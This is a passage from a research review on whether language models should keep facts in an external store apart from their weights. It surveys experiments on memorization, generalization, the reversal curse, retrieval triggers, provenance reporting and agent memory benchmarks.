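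They measured the effect with a truth ratio, which is the probability the model gives to a correct answer divided by the average probability it gives to plausible wrong ones. They also trained models without the articles in question and sorted the facts into three groups:

- Unique facts appear in only one article, and the model trained without that article gets them wrong.
- Inferred facts also appear in only one article, but the model trained without it still prefers the right answer, either because it can work it out or because a related article offers a clue.
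- Shared facts appear in several articles.

Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the model's knowledge of the unique facts but barely affected the inferred and shared facts. This closely matched the effect of retraining without the article. Two methods that adjust the weights after training damaged shared facts about as quickly as the facts they were meant to remove.

An article's selection of neurons doesn't show that the model saw the article, because the system can compute a selection for any title, including an invented one, and each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles. But comparing the model's answers with the selection on and off might reveal what it learned from that article. Banaei and colleagues needed a nearly ideal reference model to detect a single exposure, and in this design the model with an article's selection turned off is an approximate reference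 for that article. Ghosal and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to trace a model's behaviour to its sources, but they have not yet shown that the comparisons are reliable. The method would also have to find the right article first, since users ask about facts rather than titles.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) separated knowledge by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and continued until they had 65,536 groups at the lowest level. Each group has its own block of weights. For each question, the system selects the blocks that match best and adds them to a small model that handles everything else. Because each block trains only on related text, it is less likely to lose rare facts.

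For the model with 1.4 billion weights, adding a block chosen by topic made only 10% more weights active at a time. Its accuracy on the atomic numbers of the elements mentioned least often in its training text rose from 17% to 83%, and its average on tests of specific knowledge rose from 49.7 to 54.9. With the same extra block for every question, that average rose only to 51.3, so most of that gain came from choosing the block by topic.

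The facts were largely confined to the blocks. When the researchers kept a model with 410 million weights from using the best-matching sixteenth of the blocks, its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. But although the system can find the block where a fact would be stored, this doesn't show whether the fact is there, because the finest blocks in these models each cover about 780,000 documents on average, and the system always fetches the closest ones, even for topics absent from its training data.

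### Would this work in a large model?

The largest limited memory model trained from scratch has fewer than 400 million weights, which is very small by current standards. Its results suggest that looking facts up takes little capacity. Increasing Co-LMLM from 135 to 360 million weights raised its SimpleQA score by three points but slightly lowered its PopQA and FactScore results. The database supplies most of the facts needed for such tests, so a larger network may improve scores only slightly.

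The advantage over ordinary models would probably shrink. The ordinary models in these experiments could answer almost none of the SimpleQA questions, whereas leading commercial models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. A database could still help such models with facts they have stored but fail to recall.

It may also be harder to keep facts out of a larger network. With the database off, T-REx scores rose from 21.7 for the smaller Co-LMLM to 27.4 for the larger one and 33.3 for the larger one trained on web text. These scores are 57%, 59% and 66% of those of the matching ordinary models. Larger networks and more text could help models learn more from unmarked mentions, or just guess better. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

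Large models also get further training after pretraining, to follow instructions and to reason. This training changes the internal states that Co-LMLM uses as keys, so the old keys may no longer match new queries. Developers could rebuild the index by running the updated model over the whole training text again. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the index without doing so.

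## What does separation do to generalization?

The limited memory models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding, but they were tiny. DeepSeek's Engram table improved reasoning, but training adjusts the table like any other weights, so neither result settles what separation does to generalization. If a network never has to learn rare items, it may lose material it needs to handle rare cases. But a network that learns everything also absorbs errors, and it can often use what it has learned only in the form in which it learned it.

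"Separation" can mean adding a memory store to a network that still learns everything, or adding the store and also keeping its contents out of the network's weights. Only the second takes anything away from the network, and few experiments have tested it.

### Why a learner may need to fit rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman makes the best-known argument that memorization helps generalization. It concerns classification, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bird. The category "bird" contains many subgroups, such as one species photographed from below, and most of them are rare. A learner often can't classify members of a subgroup correctly until it has seen at least one.

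Suppose a training set has n photographs, and one shows an odd-looking bird unlike any other. If the bird belongs to a subgroup that makes up about one in n of all photographs, memorizing its label will help the learner classify later photographs from that subgroup. If it is an outlier that will practically never recur, memorizing the label is useless but does little harm. The learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to fit the outliers too in order to benefit from the examples that represent rare subgroups.

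Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner fails to fit),

where τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a subgroup, and E is an average over the frequencies that subgroups might have. A subgroup of frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). So τ is the average frequency of the subgroups that appeared exactly once, which is how often the learner should expect to see such a subgroup again.

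Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Here τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. With ten classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

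Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real photographs. They measured how far a network had memorized the label of example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i).

Retraining a network for every example would have taken too much computation, so they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then compared the networks that had trained on a given photograph with those that had not. About 32% of the photographs scored 0.3 or more for memorization. Removing all of these from the training set lowered accuracy by about 3.4%, while removing an equally large random selection lowered it by about 2.6%. The networks classified 1,462 test photographs, 2.9% of the test set, noticeably better because of particular memorized examples.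 For 1,298 of these, the improvement came from a single training photograph.

Experiments have measured the harm from failing to fit rare examples, at least for image classifiers, though the memorized photographs helped only slightly more than random ones. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) studied the same question in language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites both the image and language experiments as support for the theory but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

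The bound doesn't require the fitting to happen in the weights. It applies to any learner, including one that finds the most similar stored example and copies its label. A remembered example only has to influence the answers to similar new cases. A hash table can't give it that influence, because a new photograph of the same kind of bird gets an unrelated address. Searching by similarity makes that influence possible, but it also makes a store accept items that only resemble the ones it holds. A two-part system may therefore have to search the same records loosely when it generalizes and strictly when someone asks whether it has seen a particular item.

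The argument is also weak for facts like birth dates. Remembering Forger's birthday helps only with questions about Forger, so a system should lose little by leaving it to the store. The risk is in doing the same with rare items that resemble future cases, such as an unusual sentence construction or a rare combination of symptoms.

Rare items can also be useful in combination. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove that a linear model, which adds up the contributions of separate features, can learn many features from a single appearance each and then predict well when they first occur together. They also trained neural networks to add up three digits shown as images, with some digits replaced by characters from other alphabets that each appeared only once. Networks that processed each image separately could handle new examples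 containing two of these characters if they had memorized the training data, but did much worse when a strong penalty on large weights prevented memorization. A store could hold each character's value, but the system would have to fetch both values and add them. Li's Engram models, which held personal facts in separate table rows, rarely connected two of them.

### Does memorization use the same machinery as reasoning?

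If a network stores exceptions in the components it also uses for reasoning, removing the exceptions might damage the reasoning. Du, Mondorf and colleagues investigated this in *Reason to Rote* (2025) using false answers, because a network can only reproduce a randomly chosen false answer by memorizing it. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a false sum. For example, it might be taught that 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485.

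By step 4,000 of training, the network gave the correct answer to almost all of the addition problems it had seen only with false answers. It began to memorize the false answers after about step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

Even then, the network kept computing the correct sums. For about half of the problems with false answers, Du and colleagues could decode the first digit of the correct sum from the network's internal state partway through the computation. The false digit replaced it only in the last layer. One neuron had responded strongly to 3536 + 4028 before the network memorized a false sum for it, but barely responded afterwards. Its responses to other additions kept roughly the same pattern.

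A second network learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some false answers in its training data. To answer a new question of this kind, it has to identify the mentor first. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the network's internal states, it also became worse at producing the false answers it had memorized, even though it could have gone straight from the question to those answers.

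They warn that reducing memorization could therefore harm reasoning. But they found that memorized answers rely on the reasoning steps, rather than the reverse. When they replaced the activity of the addition network's later neurons with those neurons' activity before memorization, the network lost most of the false answers and solved all the new additions. So they argue for this harm from separation but did not measure it. The result better supports the claim that memorized items are hard to locate after training, which Ghosal and colleagues also found with repeated stories. That difficulty is a reason to separate memorized items from the start.

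In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) give a more direct reason to keep facts in the weights. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 invented facts for each of five relations, with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley X Cody Ross". After 20 passes through these facts, they trained the model once on half of them with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Its average accuracy on questions in new wordings rose from 36% to 76%. The model also answered in languages that this training had not used, and seven other models with up to 14 billion weights improved in the same way.

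More thorough memorization helped. The table shows results for 100 facts about authors by number of initial passes, all measured after the same single pass with a meaningful question.

| Initial passes | Accuracy on the symbol | Accuracy on new wordings after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

When the second stage used just one fact and one question, repeated eight times, accuracy on new wordings still reached about 75%.

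This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models could recite biographies they were trained on in only one wording but couldn't answer questions about them. The results may differ because only a symbol separated the name from the answer here, so the model had no other words to associate with the answer.

A database might do the same job. If it stored the facts under the relation X, the network would only have to learn that "mother" means X. However, Wu and colleagues report that their method worked better than supplying the facts in the prompt, and they have preliminary evidence that deeper memorization helps with reasoning from the facts. This is the closest their work comes to measuring a disadvantage of keeping facts outside the weights, but they didn't test a model trained from the start to use an external store.

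### When the store only votes on the next word

In a nearest-neighbour language model, the network keeps everything it has learned in its weights, and the store only adjusts its predictions. So if the model reasons worse than its network alone, the cause must be how it uses the store.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, gave three models with 7 to 8 billion weights a store of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews. The store helped all three predict Wikipedia text and lowered Llama 2's perplexity from 10.63 to 9.74. It also slightly improved results on many tests that Geng and colleagues call memory-intensive, though these mostly involve recognizing patterns, such as whether a review is positive. It didn't help with reasoning, as the results for Llama 3 8B show. In the last column, the store also contained the test questions and their answers, so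 the right answer was always among the neighbours.

| Test | Network alone | With store | With the answer always among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.0 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 25.1 | 24.5 | 49.9 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 55.8 | 53.8 | 95.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 66.0 | 64.7 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.7 | 44.3 | – |

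The measured drop is small, usually a point or two. The store also did not reliably help recall facts, since scores on NaturalQuestions barely changed.

When asked a HotpotQA question about which American actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*, the network alone correctly answered Don S. Davis. The store retrieved passages about the *Stargate SG-1* cast that didn't mention *Twin Peaks*, and their votes changed the answer to Michael Shanks. In another case, the phrase "supermarket giant" in a news story led the model to name Asda instead of Tesco as Britain's largest supermarket chain.

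The network never reads the passages used in the vote, so it can't detect when one meets only half of the question's conditions. This explains why the model still got half of the HotpotQA questions wrong when the right answer was among the neighbours. A retrieval-augmented model puts the passages in the prompt, so the network can at least reason about them.

Voting works better for rare words. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) tested whether models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ only in grammar. A person who knows the rule can apply it to unusual words, but language models do much worse with them. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, with and without a store of example text, where guessing would score 50%.

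| Type of sentence | Common words: alone | Common words: with store | Rare words: alone | Rare words: with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 96% | 95% | 71% | 83% |
| Wh-questions | 93% | 93% | 69% | 74% |
| Relative clauses | 89% | 95% | 41% | 70% |

The store narrowed the gap for all three types but didn't close it for any of them. A smaller model, trained on 50 million words of the kind children hear, showed the same pattern. Liu and Kim also cite Yuto Nishida and colleagues, who found that nearest-neighbour models don't get better at predicting the rare words themselves. So the store seems to help a model apply grammar to rare words without helping it predict when they will appear.

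Stored sentences were useful because of their structure. Random examples with the right grammatical structure helped with rare words more than the most similar examples without it, and searching by word meaning alone mostly made no difference or did harm. This also makes it harder for a system to use one store for two purposes. To judge whether it has seen a fact, the system needs the record that states that fact, but to handle an unusual sentence, it may need records about entirely different things with the same structure.

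### When copying every record makes the network worse

Particular experiences contain errors and accidents as well as patterns. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, asked how much of each record the brain's slow learner should absorb. Their model has three parts:

- The teacher stands for the environment. It takes 100 numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds some random noise.
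- The student stands for the neocortex. It has 100 adjustable weights and learns to predict the teacher's output.
- The notebook stands for the hippocampus. It has 2,000 units, stores each example immediately under a random code that uses about 5% of them, and can replay it later.

The teacher's output is y = w · x + ε, where x is the list of inputs, w the list of fixed weights and ε the noise. The notebook stored 100 examples, and in each round of training it replayed 100 of them, drawn at random, to the student. Sun and colleagues varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the predictable part of the output with the noise.

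| Signal-to-noise ratio | Share of the variation due to noise | Effect of more replay on the student's predictions for new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | None | They kept improving |
| 4 | 20% | They improved, then got worse |
| 0.05 | 95% | Any replay could make them worse |

With as many weights as examples, the student can eventually match every stored output exactly, including the noise. This requires moving its weights away from the teacher's, and every weight affects every prediction. The notebook recalled the examples accurately from the beginning, but it predicted new outputs poorly at all three noise levels because a new list of 100 numbers is unlike any it has stored.

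Sun and colleagues therefore propose that consolidation stops when more of it would harm generalization. A system could find this point by keeping 10–20% of its records out of the replay and stopping when the student's errors on them begin to rise. The notebook still has every example, which suits the seen-before question well. The student recalls the examples imperfectly, but it learns a little from each one instead of having some withheld.

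Their advice seems to contradict Feldman's advice to fit even outliers. The two models make different assumptions about how examples affect one another. In Feldman's, a wrong label for a rare subgroup mainly harms predictions about that subgroup, though Feldman accepts that memorizing a wrong label can be harmful if the training data contain many similar examples. In the model of Sun and colleagues, noise in one example affects every prediction. Language contains both kinds of material. Learning the wrong birth date for one person doesn't affect predictions about other people, but a network that learned grammar from a few garbled sentences might make mistakes everywhere.

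The harm from copying everything has been measured only in this simple linear model, and is still a theoretical argument for large language models. Du and colleagues' network memorized nearly all of its 2,000 false sums and could still add, so a larger network may be able to store noise without it affecting other answers. More data can also make a network copy less. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, reports that image generators trained on few images mostly reproduce them, but increasingly produce new images as the training set grows.

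### Facts that a model has learned but cannot use

A store may also help because training ties knowledge to the task in which the network learned it. A language model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but often can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Training on the sentence taught the model to predict "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but not to predict "Plato" from "Aristotle". The same model answers both questions easily when the sentence is in its prompt.

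Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat this as one case of a wider problem. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments with rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water in a maze, but when they were hungry or thirsty later, they ran straight to the right place. They had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether neural networks can do this, using four tasks:

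- Codebooks. Each of 4,096 codebooks translates 40 symbols into others. Some training documents define a codebook, some use it to encode a message, and some do both. For certain codebooks, the definitions include symbols that no training message ever uses. In the test, the model has to encode messages made up entirely of these symbols, without seeing the definition.
- Reversals. The training set contains 20,000 statements about 1,000 invented entities, such as "X contains Y", and the reversed versions of all but 200. The model has to supply the missing reversals.
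- Semantic structure. The model reads 11,000 short documents about 1,100 entities in a hierarchy of categories. It then answers multiple-choice questions with 64 options, some of which require it to reverse a statement or combine two of them.
- Mazes. An agent that sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it learns to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze. It then has to find the other five, which it has often passed but never had to look for.

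The ordinary models learned the components of the first two tasks well. They could recite a codebook's definition, and could encode the unused symbols if the definition was in the prompt. But without the definition in the prompt, they scored close to zero on those symbols, and did just as badly on the missing reversals.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave the models past documents or episodes to consult during both training and testing. With these, the models did very well on codebooks and reversals. In the mazes, the agents found unpractised objects much more often than before, but still far less often than practised ones. Even the ordinary agents owed part of their success to exploring.

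On the semantic task, retrieval helped less. The ordinary model could often answer by association. If most birds have wings, for example, a model can guess that eagles do without having read it. When the researchers removed most of these clues, both models did worse, and the advantage of retrieval became clearer but was still limited.

Neither retrieving irrelevant documents nor training the ordinary model on more text at a time brought a substantial improvement, which rules out simpler explanations.

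These benefits depended on two favorable conditions. The first is that the researchers chose what to retrieve. They gave the models three to seven past items, at least one of which was always relevant, and in one version of the maze task all of them were. The experiment therefore measures how much a record helps once the system has found it, but doesn't test whether the system can find it.

The second condition is practice at using information in context. The models learned to do this from training documents that contained both a fact and a use of it, such as a statement followed by its reversal. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents, the models still received the right records but got only about 12% of the missing reversals and 6% of the unused codebook symbols right. An agent without similar practice in the mazes also failed to find the unpractised objects. Lampinen and colleagues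 suspect that the benefits on the semantic task were small because its documents contained few clean examples of a fact together with its use.

The models with retrieval were trained on the same documents as the ordinary ones, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding a store but doesn't test whether keeping facts out of the weights helps or hurts.

### Repairing the problem in the weights

Changing how models are trained can also help them reverse facts, without a store. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, so that they sometimes had to predict the earlier name from the later one. On descriptions of invented celebrities, BERT-Large, an older model built for this kind of training, got 86.4% of unseen reversals right. Gemma 3 4B, which normally predicts only the next token, got 45%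 with an adapted version of the method. Ordinary next-token training scored near zero, as did the new methods when the researchers never hid the earlier name, so the models evidently had to be trained to predict it.

The models still didn't seem to store a single fact that they could read in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal states for a statement and its reversal were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier on the step from one statement's internal state to another's, to detect whether the second statement was a reversal of the first or an unrelated fact. The classifier couldn't do this for Gemma. Gemma seems to have stored the reversed fact as a second entry, though the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between the two.

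Reasoning step by step also helps. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then rewarded it for reaching correct answers after a long chain of reasoning. The model learned to recall relevant facts in writing and combine them. It became about as good at drawing conclusions from two learned facts as a model that had all the facts in its prompt. This ability carried over to a second set of facts that the model had learned but never practised reasoning about. Training on extra sentences that spelled out the implications of the first set did not help with the second.

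Strict reversals, where no other chain of facts leads to the answer, remained hard. The model could propose a name, recall what it knew about that person, and check whether this matched the question. This worked better than answering without reasoning, but the model often got the check wrong and scored well below a model with the facts in its prompt. The advantage that Lampinen and colleagues found for retrieval may therefore be much smaller in models that reason at length, but direct access to the record still helps.

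### Facts that nothing prompts the system to fetch

Each successful retrieval experiment began with a question and a relevant record. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a model can't always rely on having the relevant fact in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues likewise accept that a system can benefit from past experiences only if it retrieves the right ones.

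Facts in a model's weights can influence an answer without any search, even when nothing in the question suggests that there is anything to retrieve. Lampinen and colleagues describe an experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, in which a model learned from separate documents that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When the researchers asked the model to respond as Latent's AI, it sometimes answered in German. Nobody had asked which language to use, so a system with these facts only in its store would have had no obvious reason to look them up. The effect was usually weak, and Lampinen and colleagues think that simple associations may explain it.

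Some patterns also emerge only from many facts. The model in *Connecting the Dots* identified an unnamed city as Paris after training on its distances from other cities. None of those records names the city, so a search for its name would find nothing. A system could retrieve all the distances and work out the answer, but it would first have to identify them as relevant. If developers had excluded the distances from the training penalty, as they do with facts in limited memory models, the model might never have learned the pattern in its weights.

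A limited memory model may miss connections that an ordinary model would make unprompted. This may be the most serious drawback of keeping facts out of the weights, but the case for it is mostly argument so far, and no one seems to have measured how often it happens. The closest measurement is the count of Co-LMLM's missed lookups, but those came on direct questions, where the need for a lookup was obvious.

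Letting the network learn a little from every record, as in the model of Sun and colleagues, would reduce this drawback, because a vague association could prompt the network to search for the details. But the weights would then hold traces of the facts again, and the network could answer from them without checking the store.

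## How would a system decide to check its record, and how could it be tested?

Even a good record doesn't help if the network can answer from its weights without consulting the store. To tell whether it has seen a fact before, a two-part system has to look the fact up, judge correctly whether what it finds is a match, and report the result faithfully, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### When to look something up

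The simplest policy is to search the store for every question, but searching takes time and irrelevant passages can mislead a model, so researchers have looked for ways to search only when it helps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes several. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues proposed searching when the subject is obscure, because models know less about such subjects. FLARE drafts the next sentence and searches if any token in the draft has a low probability. Self-RAG trains the model to write special markers that indicate whether it needs to search, whether a passage is relevant, and whether the answer is supported. A successor, Search-R1, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to search and what to search for, according to the survey *Deep Research* (2025).

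*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 policies, using Llama 3.1 8B and an index of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

| When the system searches | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
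| Never | 63.6 (0) | 44.6 (0) | 17.6 (0) | 28.6 (0) |
| Always, once | 61.0 (1) | 49.6 (1) | 31.2 (1) | 41.0 (1) |
| When the model is unsure of a token in its draft answer | 65.0 (0.22) | 50.6 (0.73) | 31.2 (1.00) | 41.4 (0.99) |
| When a trained classifier predicts a need (Adaptive RAG) | 62.8 (0.54) | 49.6 (0.98) | 28.6 (0.97) | 41.4 (2.34) |
| Whenever the model becomes unsure while writing (DRAGIN) | 66.6 (2.06) | 48.0 (2.24) | 29.8 (2.14) | 43.0 (2.56) |

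On TriviaQA, searching on about a fifth of the questions worked slightly better than searching on all or none of them. On SQuAD and HotpotQA, the model was unsure about nearly everything, so searching when unsure meant searching almost every time. Each set had only 500 questions, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. DRAGIN did well on several sets, but its signal was a poor predictor of whether the model could have answered without searching, which suggests that a policy can improve answers without detecting what the model knows.

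Training can produce a much better trigger. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) taught a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. A small classifier then used the model's internal state around the marker to determine whether to search. On the questions used for development, the share of wrong answers that triggered a search rose from 15.1% to 88.2%. But averaged over six question sets, the trained model wrote the marker in only 58.7% of its wrong answers.

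All these triggers estimate whether an answer will be wrong or a search will help, not whether the store holds the fact. They are also likely to miss some of the most misleading cases. For example, Llama wrongly answered that Obama was born in Chicago. Obama is famous, so a rarity trigger would not start a search, and the model may be confident enough that an uncertainty trigger would not either.

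When a user asks whether the system has seen something, the program should always search, however confident the model is. Deciding when to search is harder for an ordinary answer, which may contain many claims the user didn't ask about. The system could search for each claim after writing it, as OLMoTrace does for exact wording. Forcing a lookup before the answer also raised Co-LMLM's scores by up to 9.3 points.

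### A novelty detector outside the model

Another approach is to give the decision to a separate detector. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, built a system in which a network with fixed weights compares each new input with the stored records. It computes a surprise score from the similarity of the best match, adjusted for how similar unrelated items usually are. The score determines the instructions that the language model receives:

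- Below 0.35, the model answers confidently from the stored record.
- Between 0.35 and 0.65, it suggests an answer but says that it is unsure.
- Above 0.65, it says that it doesn't recognize the item and asks the user what it is. The system then stores the answer.

The adjustment matters because unrelated items had a raw similarity of about 0.72. Without the adjustment, one new image scored only 0.39, and the model began to invent an identity for it. After the adjustment, known items scored about 0.14 and new ones about 1.

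Mouchon tested the detector on 15 concepts taught to the system and 15 never taught, and repeated the test with eight different draws. The detector's AUROC was 0.966. The model's stated confidence that it knew the answer scored 0.618, and the probability it gave to "yes, I know" scored 0.292, worse than chance. The comparison probably favours the detector, because "known" here meant taught to the system, while a model's confidence also reflects its original training. Mouchon drew the untaught concepts from a mixed pool, so the test gives little evidence of how well the detector can tell taught concepts from similar untaught ones. The search for stored facts was also deliberately strict, so the system can miss a record if a user's wording differs too much from it, and answer from general knowledge instead.

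Mouchon used surprise to decide what to store in a related image classifier. Keeping only the surprising examples halved the memory without measurably reducing how well the classifier retained old categories. This would be a mistake in a system that needs to know whether it has seen an item before, because an unsurprising item would leave no record.

### Choosing which store to search

Some systems have more than one store. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, 2026) argues that facts and experiences need different rules. A new fact should replace the old one, which stays on file, while memories of events should fade unless they recur. Roynard built a store of each kind and tested them on 80 questions about contradictions and the order of events. When the test specified the correct store for each question, accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 33.4%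 for a single store that treated facts and experiences alike.

The advantage depended on choosing the right store. In a smaller comparison of just two conversations, a program chose the store by keyword, and the two-store system did 12.5 percentage points worse than the single store. The pilot also did not separate the benefit of choosing a store from the benefit of the stores' different rules. When asked whether it has seen something before, a system can avoid the choice by searching every store before it reports that it has no record.

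### Misreading what the search returns

After a search returns something, the system still has to interpret it. Much of the evidence on this comes from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many sessions and often keep notes about their users.

In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) stored profiles of invented people and then asked about people who had no profile. For example, Yuki Tanaka's profile mentions a shellfish allergy, and the system is asked whether Noah Brooks, who has no profile, eats shellfish. The memory systems generally did well on these questions. But when the search returned more records, the model sometimes wrote that it had no memory of the person and then answered from someone else's profile.

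The opposite error, failing to use a relevant record, seems to be more common. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 questions about users' histories. A simple embedding search failed to find the right session for 7% of them. For another 73.3%, the search found the session but the system still answered incorrectly. When given the exact evidence for those failures, the model answered about 81% of them correctly. Finding the right session is a weak test of search, because a session can contain thousands of words and the important sentence may never reach the model.

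### Computed reports and written ones

A model can interpret a record correctly and still give a false report if it describes the result in its own words. A program can instead generate the report directly from the search result. If the search returns a matching record, the program displays "seen" with the record and its source. Otherwise, it displays "no record found".

When a model writes a sentence about its own memory, it predicts each token from its weights and everything in the prompt. A retrieved record may influence the sentence, but "I remember reading this" can be a likely output whether or not a record exists. Developers could test whether a report depends on a record by deleting the record and asking again. A report computed from the retrieval result must change unless another record matches, but a sentence the model writes might stay the same.

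*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested how well models can report where information came from. Six models, versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, worked through a series of word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked immediately, the models correctly identified all the words they had supplied. When asked after the whole series, they gave the right source for 66% of the user's words but only 48% of their own, where guessing would average 50%. Their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. A program with the transcript could have answered every question by checking who wrote the word.

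Mouchon's system shows the same gap. A simulated sleep phase moves facts from a temporary store to a permanent one, and the program can then identify exactly which store supplied an answer. The model described facts as established knowledge 71% of the time after the move, but also 42% of the time before it.

A computed report is only as accurate as the search behind it, so it can show a false match, or "no record found" for something the store should have contained. The report also has to reach the user directly, because a model that rewrites it can change its content.

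### Four possible reports

"Seen" and "not seen" leave out much of what a user might want to know. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that an agent's memory keep raw observations apart from extracted facts and from memories that the system has inferred or revised. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) likewise separates facts tied to a source from inferences that may change. A two-part system that kept such distinctions could give four different reports:

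| Report | What it requires | Example for Forger's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in a named source | A record that states the fact | A stored biography gives October 2, 1996 |
| Inferred from seen facts | Records from which the fact follows, though none states it | A stored article describes Forger's thirtieth birthday party on October 2, 2026 |
| General impression | No such records, but the network offers an answer | The network suggests October 2 |
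| No record | No such records and no answer from the network | The system declines to give a date |

None of these reports establishes that the date is true, which is why the first needs to name its source.

A program can compute the first report directly if the search is reliable. For the second, it can confirm that the cited records exist, but a model usually has to judge whether the fact follows from them. The third and fourth reports both follow a failed search and differ only in whether the network produces an answer. Both are less reliable if the store is incomplete.

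*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) offers some evidence that keeping track of sources also improves ordinary answers. The memory system it describes labels each item by its origin and by whether it can support a factual claim. This system outperformed existing memory systems on two benchmarks.

### Agents that log their own sessions

An agent can check whether it has seen something before if its software keeps a log. Every message and search result passes through that software, which can save each one with its time and sender. The log then covers everything the agent has encountered since it began work, but not what its language model learned in training.

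Many memory systems don't keep such a log. They use a language model to extract important facts from each conversation, then merge or overwrite them. *Agent Zero Memory* reports that the popular system Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact, and that another system, Memobase, deletes its sources. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) found that even the better of two extraction methods preserved only 84.5% of the facts correctly. In one case, a system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and an entry about a passing cold later replaced it.

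A memory system can also store things that the user never said. In *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the assistant mentioned 2,648 false details about users, which the users did not confirm. In the shorter version of the test, five systems stored between 19% and 55% of these details. A later search would find the false detail stored as a memory. A raw log would also contain it, but would list the assistant as the speaker.

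Several benchmarks include questions about things that never happened. Some questions in LongMemEval are about information that never came up, and *HEAMS* (2026) marks a response to these as correct if the model recognizes that the question is unanswerable. The version of LongMemEval in *Drawing on Memory* (2026) has 20 such questions out of 100. That is too few to measure a low false-alarm rate, because a system with a true rate of 10% would have about a one-in-eight chance of making no mistakes on them.

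Overall scores on LongMemEval are now high. *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (2026) reports 84.6% or 88.4% for its best system, depending on which model graded the answers. These overall scores don't show how often a system accepts something that never happened.

MemTrace reports this separately. Long and colleagues asked 13 systems about facts the user had never mentioned, so an invented answer was a false alarm. Other questions contained a premise that contradicted the user's history. The table shows results for five of the systems, in percent. The last column gives accuracy on real facts late in a long history.

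| System | False alarms on unmentioned facts | False premises corrected | Declined to answer on false premises | Accuracy on real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.7 | 14.6 | 82.5 | 23.1 |
| AMem | 2.6 | 20.1 | 78.3 | 30.7 |
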